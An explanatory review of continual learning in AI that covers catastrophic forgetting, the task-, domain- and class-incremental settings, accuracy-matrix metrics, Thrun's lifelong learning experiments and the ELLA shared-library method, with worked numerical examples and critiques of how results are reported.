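# Continual learning in AI systems: the main approaches and why they are hard to evaluate

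## What continual learning asks for and how it is scored

Continual learning, or lifelong learning, is the problem of making one system learn many tasks in sequence, building on what it already knows without forgetting it. A task is a part of the sequence with its own data and goal, such as telling two handwritten digits apart or playing one video game. The data arrive as a stream, in an order the learner does not choose, and once a task is over, the learner has little or no access to that task's data.

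Most machine learning avoids the problem because engineers collect the data first, train a network on all of it and then stop training. When new data arrive, companies tend to retrain the network from scratch on old and new data together (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Retraining works, but it is expensive and requires keeping the old data, which privacy rules sometimes forbid. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes both obstacles for large language models.

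### Why training in sequence erases earlier learning

A neural network turns an input into an answer using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

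Shuffling the training examples helps keep a network from losing one task while it learns another. If the data for two tasks, A and B, are mixed at random, each batch holds some of both, and each step follows the average of the two gradients. When a step that helps with B increases the errors on A, A's gradient grows too, and the next steps pull the weights back, so training ends at weights that work for both tasks.

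Suppose a network trains on task A alone until it does well, and then on task B alone. A small step on B with step size η changes A's loss by about −η(g_A · g_B), where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses. A's loss therefore rises whenever the gradients point in opposing directions, and the batches no longer contain examples of A to correct this. At the start of B's training, g_A is close to zero because training has just minimized A's loss. How much A's loss rises then depends on how far the weights move and in which directions. If they move by d, the loss rises by roughly ½ dᵀHd, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how steeply A's loss curves around its minimum. Changing weights that A relies on raises its loss much more than changing weights it hardly uses, but B's gradient contains no information about which weights A relies on.

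The result is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks when training moves on to later ones. Van de Ven and colleagues point out in their 2024 review that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples alternate, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

Researchers in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but they expected the disturbance to be mild. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one, until it answered all of them correctly, and then taught it the 17 that involve adding two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the old sums fell from 100% to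 20% within five training trials on the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting list forget the first list gradually, and this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to use the word "catastrophic".

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks that studied items one after another for a memory test. The networks also had trouble telling studied items from new ones, and further learning could make this worse. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one that began with some memory already in place, but none solved these problems.

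How much a network appears to have forgotten depends partly on how forgetting is measured. The early studies checked whether the network could still produce the old answer. Hetherington and Seidenberg timed how long it took to relearn the old material, and often found that a network that seemed to have lost everything recovered very quickly. French reports that later work found cases of more severe loss. Test accuracy, the usual measure today, does not distinguish such cases from those where the network can quickly relearn the material.

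### Stability, plasticity and two reference points

A continual learner needs stability, the ability to keep old skills, and plasticity, the ability to acquire new ones. Either is easy to get alone. Freezing every weight after the first task fully preserves the network's performance on that task but prevents it from learning anything more. If all the weights can change, the network learns each new task at the expense of the previous ones.

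Improving a network's stability, or how well it retains what it has learned, often reduces its plasticity, or ability to learn new things, and vice versa. French traces this conflict to the use of a single set of weights for every input, which also makes these networks useful because what they learn from one example carries over to similar ones. Many early remedies reduced forgetting by making different inputs use more separate parts of the network. But those that did so by keeping only a few units active at a time also made the networks generalize less well to new examples. Plasticity can also fail for another reason, since some networks lose the ability to learn anything new over a long stream of data, even when they aren't tested on old tasks.

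Researchers usually compare a method with two baselines. Sequential fine-tuning, the lower baseline, trains the network on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. Joint training, the upper baseline, trains it on the data from all tasks at once. Joint training is not a valid solution to the continual learning problem, but it shows roughly how well the same network can perform when it does not have to learn the tasks in order.

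### Three ways to set the same test

The gap between the two baselines depends heavily on what the learner must do at test time. The standard illustration uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. A network trains on five pairs of digits in turn (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9). After training on all five pairs, it receives an image of a 2.

In the task-incremental setting, the network also receives a task label, which here identifies the second pair, so it only has to choose between 2 and 3. In the domain-incremental setting, the network receives no label and doesn't need one, because for every pair it only has to classify the digit as even or odd. In the class-incremental setting, the network again receives no label but must choose among all ten digits.

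van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, define the settings by the function the network has to learn. Let x be the image, c the pair it comes from and y its place within the pair. Task-incremental learning maps x and c to y. Domain-incremental learning maps x alone to y. Class-incremental learning maps x to both c and y, so the network has to work out for itself what the task label would have supplied. Some papers use older names, and *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* gives both sets: "multi-headed" for the task-incremental setting and "single-headed" for the class-incremental one.

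The two baselines from the 2022 experiment show how much the setting matters. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained for 2,000 steps on each pair. The experimenters paired the digits at random for each of 20 runs, so "even or odd" here means "first or second digit of its pair".

| Setting | Choice at test time | Accuracy from guessing | Sequential fine-tuning | Joint training |
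|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | two digits of a known pair | 50% | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | first or second of an unknown pair | 50% | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | all ten digits | 10% | 19.9% | 98.2% |

Joint training has almost the same accuracy in both settings. Sequential fine-tuning does reasonably well in the task-incremental setting but drops to 19.9% when all ten output units compete. That is close to the share of test images that belong to the last pair, which is what a network would score if it recognized the last two digits and got the other eight wrong. The drop comes from the loss function, because each training step lowers the score of every competing digit except the correct one. While the network trains on 8 and 9, the digits 0 to 7 are never correct, so every step lowers their scores. In the task-incremental setting, the loss includes only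 the two units of the current pair, so it doesn't push the others down.

Class-incremental learning is also difficult because a network that trains on 0 against 1 and later on 2 against 3 never gets to compare a 1 with a 2, yet the test requires that comparison. Task-incremental learning can be too easy a test, since a learner that is given the task label could keep a separate small network for each pair of digits and forget nothing. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore argue that the challenge in this setting is to make tasks help one another, or to save computation by sharing between tasks, rather than only to avoid forgetting. The methods that score well also differ from one setting to the next.

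All three settings usually have sharp boundaries between tasks, but in task-free continual learning, one task gradually replaces the next. For example, the share of 0s and 1s in the stream falls while the share of 2s and 3s rises. Either kind of transition can be used whether or not the learner gets a task label at test time. Gradual transitions are a problem for some methods that perform a special operation at each boundary, such as saving a copy of the network, because there is no obvious moment to do it. Another common variation, online continual learning, lets the learner see each example only once.

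### The accuracy matrix

Most papers score a continual learner with a table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) set out in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. After each task, the experimenter tests the learner on all T tasks. The entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after learning task i. The diagonal holds the accuracy on each task just after learning it, the entries below the diagonal track what happens to it later, and the entries above the diagonal show performance on tasks still to come. Three numbers summarize the table:

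Average accuracy = (R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)) / T

Backward transfer = the sum of R(T,j) − R(j,j) for j = 1 to T−1, divided by T−1

Forward transfer = the sum of R(j−1,j) − b(j) for j = 2 to T, divided by T−1

Here b(j) is the accuracy on task j of an untrained network with random weights. Backward transfer is negative when the learner forgets earlier tasks and positive when training on later tasks improves performance on them. Forward transfer measures how well the learner does on a task before training on it.

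Consider two invented learners, one flexible and one rigid, on three tasks. The entries above the diagonal are left out.

| After learning | Flexible: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | Rigid: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | | | 0.95 | | |
| Task 2 | 0.70 | 0.93 | | 0.94 | 0.60 | |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The flexible learner has an average accuracy of (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.94) / 3 = 0.763. Its backward transfer is ((0.60 − 0.95) + (0.75 − 0.93)) / 2 = −0.265, which is heavy forgetting. The rigid learner forgets almost nothing, with a backward transfer of −0.005, but it is the worse learner because its average accuracy is only 0.68. If each task is a choice between two digits, its accuracy of 0.50 on the third task is no better than chance.

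Forward transfer uses two entries from above the diagonal. Suppose the flexible learner scores 0.55 on task 2 and 0.58 on task 3 just before training on each, and an untrained network scores 0.50 on both. Forward transfer is then (0.05 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.065. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected little forward transfer when the task label is only a number, because a number doesn't describe the new task.

The mean of the diagonal exposes the rigid learner directly. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) reports this mean, under the name learning accuracy, next to the three standard metrics. It is 0.94 for the flexible learner and 0.683 for the rigid one. A little algebra ties it to the others:

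Average accuracy = learning accuracy + ((T−1)/T) × backward transfer

A low average accuracy can come from poor learning, forgetting, or both, and neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is enough to tell which. In their 2024 review, van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of a learner that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, which has the same average as one with the reverse scores.

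Real experiments also produce scores that look like those of a rigid system. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks, each made of digits rotated by a different fixed angle, with 1,000 examples per task. One comparison system used a separate network for each task, with a twentieth of the usual hidden units. After a single pass through the data, its average accuracy was 0.56. Its backward transfer was necessarily zero, because training on one task could not change the networks for earlier tasks. A single full-sized network trained on the same data in shuffled order reached an average accuracy of 0.83.

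In their results for plain sequential training, a single network given one pass over each task had an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40. By the formula above, learning accuracy was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The extra training therefore helped the network learn each task, even though its final average accuracy was lower, and the one-pass network's low forgetting is partly due to learning less in the first place.

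Definitions also vary between papers, which makes published numbers harder to compare than they look:

- *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021) measures forgetting from the best accuracy the learner ever reached on a task, and not from its accuracy just after learning it. If accuracy on a task goes from 0.80 up to 0.90 and back to 0.80, backward transfer on that task is zero, but forgetting is 0.10.
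- *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022) gives a version of forward transfer that compares accuracy after learning a task with the accuracy of a network that trains on that task alone. If such networks score 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94 on the three tasks above, the rigid learner gets −0.257 and the flexible one gets zero.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato sensibly compare models on average accuracy first, then use the two transfer scores to choose between models with similar accuracy. None of these scores measures memory use or computation. A method that stores every example and retrains on all of them would score very well, so a fair comparison has to report those too.

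### Families of method

Surveys divide the methods up differently. Chen and colleagues count three traditional families and the 2024 review by van de Ven and colleagues counts six. The main ideas are these:

- Replay mixes stored or generated examples of old tasks into the training on new ones.
- Parameter regularization adds a penalty to the loss for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks.
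- Functional regularization penalizes changes in the network's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, and lets the weights move as long as those outputs stay put.
- Optimization-based methods change the update step, for example by removing the part of it that would raise the loss on old tasks.
- Architectural methods reserve parts of the network for particular tasks, or add new parts as tasks arrive.
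- Template-based methods keep a summary of each class and assign an input to the class whose summary fits it best.
- Shared-library methods build the model for each task out of a common set of components.
- Meta-learning trains a network in advance so that its later updates interfere less with one another.

Classical methods mostly store what a system has learned in a network's weights, and they do the learning in a training stage before anyone uses the system. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems built on language models have moved away from both practices. Such an agent can write notes to a memory that lasts across sessions, collect reusable skills, or revise its own written instructions. Later it reads some of this material back into its context (the text the model processes before it answers), so its behavior changes while its weights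 stay the same.

Hou and colleagues count what a model does while answering as learning only if the effects persist afterward. Drawing many candidate answers and picking the best can improve one response, but it usually leaves the system unchanged. An accuracy matrix is hard to fill in for an agent that learns as it works, because there may be no separate training phase to mark the end of a row. Continual Learning Bench, a benchmark for such agents, scores gain, which is the reward of a system that keeps its experience minus the reward of the same system when it starts each problem afresh.

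## Thrun's lifelong learning experiments in object recognition

Early work under the name lifelong learning was mostly about transfer rather than forgetting. Sebastian Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* (1995) tested whether a program that had already learned to recognize several objects needed fewer examples to learn the next one. People can often learn a new category from a single example, which Thrun attributed partly to their experience with related problems. Most learning programs of the time learned each problem only from that problem's training data.

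The idea came from robotics, where examples are hard to get because a physical machine has to move around to collect them. Thrun and Tom Mitchell set out the lifelong learning framework in a 1993 report, later published as *Lifelong Robot Learning* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1995). They argued that a robot should carry knowledge about itself and its surroundings from one task to the next. In *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control* (Thrun, 1994), a robot called Xavier used networks that predicted its sensor readings after each possible action. It learned to reach a fixed target in fewer than 19 attempts with these networks, compared with fewer than 24 without them. When Thrun moved the target or blocked the path after training, Xavier succeeded more than 90% of the time with the networks and consistently failed without them. The attempt counts exclude the roughly 700 earlier episodes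 used to train the networks, and Thrun acknowledged that he had not yet tested the approach on multiple control tasks in practice.

Mark Ring was working on a similar goal at the University of Texas, under the name "continual learning". Ring (1994), in *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, defined it as "the constant development of complex behaviors with no final end in mind". Ring's agent, CHILD, learned from rewards and extended its network as it went, so that it could build on skills from one task to learn harder ones. The book *Learning to Learn*, which Thrun edited with Lorien Pratt, contains Ring's *CHILD* (1997) and Thrun's *Lifelong Learning Algorithms* (1998).

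### Support sets and how to use them

In the object recognition experiments, each task is a yes-or-no question about an image, such as whether it shows a bottle. When the learner reaches task n, it has a small training set for that task and all the stored examples from the previous n−1 tasks. Thrun calls these stored examples support sets.

The learner can't just add the support sets to its training data, because their labels are for other objects. An image labeled "yes, a bottle" is not an example of a shoe. But moving, rotating or relighting an object doesn't change what it is, and a learner could learn this from images of bottles and then use it to recognize shoes.

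Thrun compared several ways of using the support sets with three standard methods that don't use them. Nearest neighbor gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. Shepard's method averages the labels of all training images, giving more weight to the similar ones. Back-propagation trains a neural network by ordinary gradient descent. The first two methods depend on a measure of distance between images. Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor measure when the same shoe can appear on the left of one picture and the right of another.

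One remedy is to train a network g that turns each image x into a new representation, a set of numbers. Training on the support sets brings the representations of images of the same object closer together and moves them further from those of the counterexamples. Shepard's method then uses g(x) instead of the raw image x.

Another is to learn the distance function itself. Thrun trained a network d on pairs of images from the support sets, with a target of 1 if both show the object in question and 0 if only one does. The network never needs to know which object it is, so every support set can contribute to its training. To decide whether a new image x shows a shoe, the method compares it with each known shoe image x′, treats the outputs as probabilities and combines them:

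P(x is a shoe) = 1 − 1 / (1 + R), where R is the product of d(x,x′) / (1 − d(x,x′)) over all known shoe images x′

If d gives 0.8 for one known shoe and 0.6 for another, R is 4 × 1.5 = 6 and the probability that x is a shoe is 6/7, or about 0.86. An output below 0.5 counts as evidence that x is not a shoe.

Explanation-based neural network learning (EBNN) uses d to help train a new network. Ordinary training gives the new network only the correct output for each training image. EBNN also gives it the slopes of the target function at that image, meaning how the output should change if any input value changed slightly. To estimate these slopes, EBNN holds one input of d fixed at a known shoe image, which turns d into a rough shoe recognizer, and takes the gradient of that recognizer at the training image x. If d has learned that brightness doesn't matter, the slopes for brightness will be close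 to zero, and the new network learns to ignore brightness too. Because the new network is also trained on the labels, enough training examples can overrule bad slopes. *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning* (Thrun, 1996) also applies EBNN to robotics and chess.

The remaining method, learning with hints, trains one network on all n tasks at once, with a separate output for each. The tasks share the network's internal units, so examples from the old tasks help shape the features available for the new one. Caruana, also at Carnegie Mellon, had evidence that training a network on related tasks together improved results in real applications.

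### Telling a shoe from sunglasses

Thrun photographed seven objects 100 times each against white cardboard, varying their position and orientation and often the lighting. The program reduced each photograph to a grid of 10 by 10 points, with values for color, brightness and saturation. Photographs of five objects (a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a can and a book) made up the support sets. The new task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses. Neither appeared in the support sets, so those images could not serve as extra training examples for it.

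The table gives the average accuracy over 100 runs, where guessing would score 50%. The standard deviations are for the runs with one image of each object.

| Method | Uses support sets | One image of each | Standard deviation | 20 images in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbor | no | 60.4% | 8.3 | 81.0% |
| Shepard's method | no | 60.4% | 8.3 | 70.5% |
| Back-propagation | no | 59.7% | 9.0 | 88.4% |
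| Learning with hints | yes | 62.1% | 10.2 | not available |
| Learned representation | yes | 74.4% | 18.5 | 81.7% |
| Learned distance | yes | 75.2% | 18.9 | 87.3% |
| EBNN | yes | 74.8% | 11.1 | 90.8% |

With one image of each object, three of the four transfer methods scored about 15 points higher than the standard ones. The averages are fairly reliable because there were 100 runs, but the individual runs varied widely. A run one standard deviation below the learned distance's average would score 56.3%, which is worse than the average for plain nearest neighbor. EBNN had almost the same average as the learned distance, with much less variation.

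Learning with hints gained little. *Lifelong Learning* (Thrun, 1995), the longer version of the study, reports that the method's lead over nearest neighbor was not statistically significant, so the claim that transfer helped "across the board" is too strong. Hints did help indirectly, by improving the distance networks. In *Learning One More Thing* (Thrun and Mitchell, 1994), which used the same photographs, the first distance networks reached at most 62.0% accuracy on new pairs of images of the old objects, and only 53.2% on the shoe and sunglasses. Adding hints, in the form of outputs that named the object in each image, raised these figures to 79.5% and 67.0%.

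Experience with other objects mainly made up for a lack of examples of the new one. With 20 training images, the choice of algorithm mattered more than transfer. Plain back-propagation overtook both the learned representation and the learned distance, and EBNN's lead over back-propagation shrank from 15.1 points to 2.4.

EBNN also depended less on good support sets. With only two support sets, its accuracy hardly changed, while the learned distance's accuracy fell by roughly ten points. When Thrun replaced the trained distance network with one that had random weights, EBNN did about as well as back-propagation, but the learned distance on its own was no better than guessing.

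Much of the transferred knowledge seems to have concerned color. Thrun had chosen objects that differ in color and size, and in the 1994 experiments the slopes for color were about twice as large as those for brightness. Removing color information reduced EBNN's accuracy from 74.8% to 57.9%, while removing brightness did no harm. There was also some evidence that EBNN had learned, more generally, not to identify objects by their position. In one run, the two training objects were in different places, and back-propagation wrongly relied mainly on location and scored 52.5%, while EBNN, trained on the same two images, scored 85.5%.

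### Why earlier tasks can save examples

Thrun also gave a mathematical argument for transfer. Suppose a learner has to choose among |H| candidate functions. By a standard result in learning theory, the following number of noise-free examples is enough to ensure, with probability 1−δ, that any candidate that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε:

N = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (−ln(1−ε))

Ruling out candidates in advance therefore reduces the number of examples needed. Suppose there are m properties that the functions might share, such as being unaffected by rotation, and each holds for a fraction p of the candidates. The learner finds l properties that hold in all n−1 support sets and rules out any candidate for the new function that lacks one of them. This shrinks the set of candidates by a factor of p^l. The risk of ruling out the correct function is at most p^(n−1) × m^l.

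In Thrun's example, p = 0.01, m = 100, l = 3 and there are ten support sets. The number of candidates falls from 100 million to 100, and with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, N falls from about 2,062 to 687. The risk of error is at most 10⁻¹⁴. But with only three support sets, the same formula gives a bound of 1, which provides no guarantee. A learner with few earlier tasks could easily mistake a coincidence for a rule. The argument also requires that the properties are independent and that the learner can check them without error, which Thrun called "somewhat unrealistic".

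### When the old tasks are unrelated

The shoe experiment used five support tasks that closely resembled the new one, and the methods gave them all equal weight. Thrun and O'Sullivan (1996), in *Discovering Structure in Multiple Learning Tasks*, looked at what happens when most of the old tasks are irrelevant. Their task-clustering (TC) algorithm uses nearest neighbor with an adjustable distance:

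dist(x,y) = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²)

The weight wᵢ sets how much input i counts. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each old task, find the weights that bring examples of the same class close together and move different classes apart.
2. For every pair of old tasks, measure how accurate nearest neighbor is on one task when it uses the weights from the other.
3. Group the tasks so that the average accuracy from sharing weights within groups is as high as possible, and compute one set of weights for each group.
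4. When a new task arrives, pick the group whose weights best suit its first few examples.

Two tasks count as related here if sharing weights between them works, so nobody has to judge in advance which tasks are similar.

The experiments used camera images and sonar readings from the robot Xavier, and the new task was to tell open doors from closed ones. When the 12 old tasks all involved recognizing people, landmarks or places, a learner that used all of them together needed only 55.2% as many examples as the best method without transfer. Thrun and O'Sullivan then built a harder collection from four person-recognition tasks, a copy of those four with the pixels shuffled the same way in every task, and another copy with a different shuffle for each task. Only the four original tasks could help with the door task.

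Using all 12 tasks now raised the average error to 19.7%, about a tenth higher than that of the best method without transfer. TC with three groups reduced the error to 14.5% and needed 21.5% fewer examples than the best method without transfer. It is less certain that using every task does harm than that selecting among them helps. In *Clustering Learning Tasks and the Selective Cross-Task Transfer of Knowledge*, Thrun and O'Sullivan (1995) found that in an earlier version of the experiment, using all the old tasks was slightly better than using none, and selecting a group was better still.

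TC was least reliable when training examples were few, which is when transfer mattered most. With four groups and one example each of an open and a closed door, it chose the right group in 59% of runs. This rose to 91% with 20 examples and 100% with 32 or more.

### Why forgetting could not appear

Thrun's shoe experiment measured one entry of the accuracy matrix, the accuracy on the last task just after learning it, and compared it with the score of a learner that had no earlier tasks. This comparison captures a kind of forward transfer that the formula from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato would miss, because Thrun's methods could be unable to recognize a shoe before training on the task and still learn to do so from fewer examples.

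The experiments did not test whether the system could still recognize the bottle. Such a test would have shown little, because the learner kept every old image and trained on all five support sets together. The order of the earlier tasks made no difference, so the system did not really learn them in sequence. Thrun recognized that keeping all the data would be impractical with many tasks, and warned that networks trained on one task after another might quickly forget what they had learned.

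*Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* describes a lasting split in the field, in which research on forgetting focused on the first task in a sequence and research on meta-learning focused on the last. The paper's experiments measured both the effort needed to learn each new task and the damage to earlier ones. Later meta-learning methods also combined the two concerns. ELLA, a more direct successor to Thrun's work, kept the emphasis on transfer but replaced the growing store of examples with a shared library of model components.

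## ELLA and its shared library of model components

The Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithm (ELLA) builds each task's model from a small shared library of components. Ruvolo and Eaton (2013) set a more demanding goal than Thrun had. Their learner may have to make predictions for any earlier task at any time, so it must do well on all its tasks, not only the newest.

ELLA works with linear models, which multiply each of d input features by a number and add up the results. For yes-or-no questions, a logistic function then turns the total into a probability. The d numbers make up the task's parameter vector, θ. ELLA assumes that the vector for each task t is a mixture of k components:

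θ(t) = L s(t)

The library L is a table with d rows and k columns. Each column is one component and has the same form as a complete model. The list s(t) holds k coefficients, which set how much of each component task t uses. ELLA favors sparse lists, in which most coefficients are zero, so that each component captures something several tasks can reuse. Tasks can share some components and differ in others, whereas Thrun and O'Sullivan's clustering method put each task in a single group.

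### The objective and two shortcuts

After T tasks, the ideal library is the one that minimizes

(1/T) Σₜ min over s(t) of [ average loss of L s(t) on task t's data + μ‖s(t)‖₁ ] + λ‖L‖²

The average loss measures how badly the mixture fits each task. The next term sums the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes small ones to exactly zero. The last term sums the squares of the entries in L. Without it, making the components huge and the coefficients tiny could avoid the sparsity penalty. The constants μ and λ set the strength of the two penalties.

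This objective comes almost unchanged from GO-MTL, a method that Kumar and Daumé published in 2012 for learning many tasks together. GO-MTL alternates between improving L with the coefficients fixed and improving the coefficients with L fixed until the result settles. This is impractical for a long stream of tasks because it needs the data from every task and has to recompute every task's coefficients each time L changes.

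ELLA avoids going back to old data by approximating each task's loss. It first finds the vector θ(t) that fits task t best on its own. As in the earlier estimate of forgetting, moving from there to L s(t) raises the loss by roughly

(θ(t) − L s(t))ᵀ D(t) (θ(t) − L s(t))

where D(t) is half the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at θ(t). θ(t) and D(t) can therefore stand in for all of the task's examples. The approximation is exact for linear regression with squared error, but not for logistic regression. Elastic Weight Consolidation later used a similar quadratic approximation in neural networks.

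The other shortcut is to compute s(t) only when data for task t arrive, so the work per update doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

### One update, with numbers

When a new task arrives, ELLA takes three steps:

1. Fit the task alone to get θ(t), and compute D(t).
2. Hold L fixed and find the s(t) that minimizes the approximate loss plus μ‖s(t)‖₁. This is a lasso problem, a standard form of sparse regression.
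3. Hold all the coefficients fixed and find the L that minimizes the average approximate loss over every task so far, plus λ‖L‖².

The last step amounts to solving a set of linear equations. ELLA stores these equations as running sums, to which each task adds its own terms. If more data arrive for an old task, ELLA subtracts that task's terms, refits it on its old and new data together, and adds the new terms. It therefore has to keep the data for any task that might return.

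Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three features and two components, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Task 1 uses only the first component and task 2 uses only the second, each with a coefficient of 1. Both mixtures match the parameters ELLA found when it fitted each task alone. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that D is the identity matrix for every task, so that errors in all three parameters count equally, and that λ is small enough to ignore.

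When task 3 arrives, fitting it alone gives (2.2, 1.8, 0.1). The best coefficients would be (2, 0.1) with no sparsity penalty. With μ = 0.4 they are (1.9, 0), so ELLA treats the 0.1 on the third feature as noise.

Tasks 1 and 3 now share the first component, and the best compromise between them is

[1 × (1, 1, 0) + 1.9 × (2.2, 1.8, 0.1)] / (1² + 1.9²) ≈ (1.12, 0.96, 0.04)

The coefficients for task 1 are the same as before, but its model has moved from (1, 1, 0) to (1.12, 0.96, 0.04). Suppose the true values for task 1 were (1.1, 0.9, 0), and the first estimate was off because the training set was small and noisy. The squared error of the task's parameters then falls from 0.02 to about 0.006, without any new data for task 1. If (1, 1, 0) was correct all along, the error rises from zero to about 0.019. Improvement and forgetting in ELLA thus both come from changes to the shared components.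 The running sums limit forgetting because they still include task 1's contribution.

### What the proofs cover

Ruvolo and Eaton proved that changes to the library shrink in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of tasks. They also showed that, as T grows, the average approximate loss with old coefficients left fixed converges to the same value as the loss with the best coefficients for every task. The library approaches a stationary point of the expected loss, which is not necessarily the best possible library.

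The proofs assume that tasks come independently from one fixed distribution. A task stream that drifts or runs from easy to hard breaks this assumption. The result about fixed coefficients is also about an average, so a few early tasks could keep poor coefficients forever without affecting it.

### Close to joint training, but so were separate models

Ruvolo and Eaton tested ELLA on one synthetic collection of tasks and three real ones. They generated the 100 synthetic tasks from six hidden components, so ELLA's main assumption, that tasks share components, was true by design. The first real collection involved detecting land mines from radar data, with one task for each of 29 regions. The second had 21 tasks, each of which involved recognizing one of three facial movements in one of seven people. The third involved predicting London students' exam scores, with one task for each of 139 schools.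 ELLA learned each collection in 100 random task orders.

The measure for the mines and faces was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The measure for the other two collections was root-mean-square error, where lower is better. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the result for GO-MTL, which trained on all tasks jointly.

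| Tasks | GO-MTL | ELLA | Separate models | Speed of ELLA relative to GO-MTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mines | AUC 0.780 | 99.7% | 98.0% | 1,350 times |
| Facial expressions | AUC 0.658 | 99.4% | 97.3% | 1,828 times |
| London schools | error 10.10 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 2,721 times |
| Synthetic | error 1.084 | 97.7% | 92.9% | 5,026 times |

GO-MTL took 231 seconds to learn the land mine tasks, and ELLA took about 0.2. Ruvolo and Eaton also report speedups of at least 38,400 times for adding one new task, but these are just the speedups for learning all the tasks multiplied by the number of tasks, since GO-MTL has to start over whenever a task arrives.

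The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because separate models, which share nothing, already reached 97% to 98% of the joint result on the real tasks, leaving little for sharing to add. The separate models also trained even faster than ELLA. The share of the gap between separate and joint training that ELLA closed is more informative. It was about 87% for land mines, 76% for faces, 61% for schools and 68% for the synthetic tasks.

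Expressing AUC as a percentage of GO-MTL's also makes every method look good, because random guessing, with an AUC of 0.5, would score 76% on the face data. When only AUC above 0.5 is counted, separate models reached about 89% of GO-MTL's result on that data and ELLA about 97%. Sharing may therefore have mattered more for faces than the table suggests, though the standard deviations for both methods were over three percentage points.

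Ruvolo and Eaton chose ELLA's settings using only the training data, but they chose its rivals' settings to maximize scores on the test data. This probably inflated the scores for GO-MTL and the separate models, so ELLA's real advantage over separate models may be somewhat larger than reported. OMTL, an earlier online method, was also tuned on the test data but scored only 82.2% of the joint result on land mines.

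Learning later tasks usually improved ELLA's performance on earlier ones (positive backward transfer) in all four collections, and the tasks learned first improved most. Part of this improvement probably reflects a low starting point, because ELLA built its first models from a library based on very few tasks.

### Did these tasks need a library?

Mendez and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, later used the same three real collections to compare a shared library, trained differently from ELLA, with a simpler alternative, a single linear model for all tasks. Both learners replayed some stored examples from old tasks. On the London schools, the single model had an error of 10.34, against 10.65 for the library. On land mines, the single model's accuracy was 93.5% and the library's was 93.6%, although plain accuracy is not very informative when one answer is much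 more common than the other. Mendez and Eaton concluded that the tasks in these two collections are so similar that one model can cover them.

On the facial expression tasks, by contrast, the library reached 79.0% and the single model 66.4%. The library also reduced forgetting. When Mendez and Eaton removed replay and all other protection against forgetting, the library still scored 79.0% on the facial expression tasks, while the single model fell to 57.0%. On the school tasks, the single model's error rose to 18.01, while the library's rose only to 10.87.

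Ruvolo and Eaton (2014) acknowledged in *Online Multi-Task Learning via Sparse Dictionary Optimization* that fixed coefficients may also have limited ELLA's performance. They tried a variant, ELLA-SVD, that adjusts a component together with the coefficients of every task that uses it. It beat the original on the land mine data but did poorly on the face data, and on the London schools data it got worse as it learned more tasks. ELLA-SVD replaces the separate curvature matrices with one rescaled average, which was a bad fit for schools whose data differed widely. A hybrid that skipped harmful updates did about as well as the best method on each real dataset, but the original ELLA remained clearly better on the synthetic tasks. Ruvolo and Eaton used all the tasks to set k and λ for these comparisons, and described adjusting them as tasks arrive as an open problem.

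ELLA also needs a task label for every input to select the right coefficients. Labels are easy to supply when the task is a school or a region, but needing them rules out the class-incremental setting. Computation is another limit, since each update takes time proportional to k²d³, plus the time to fit the new task alone. *Representation as a Service* (2014) calls ELLA the best known method for lifelong learning over many tasks, but inefficient for inputs with many features. In the facial expression tests, Ruvolo and Eaton compressed 2,880 image features to 100 before training. Using all of them would have made d³ more than 20,000 times larger.

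### From linear models to robots and deep networks

The same library can hold parts of policies, the rules by which an agent chooses its actions. In *Online Multi-Task Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues (2014) replaced the loss in ELLA's objective with the negative expected reward and called the result PG-ELLA. They tested it on 30 versions of each of three simulated mechanical systems, such as a cart balancing a pole, and on 15 simulated quadrotor drones. Training that started from a policy built from the library performed better than standard learning, both at the start and at the end. The benefit grew as the library covered more tasks.

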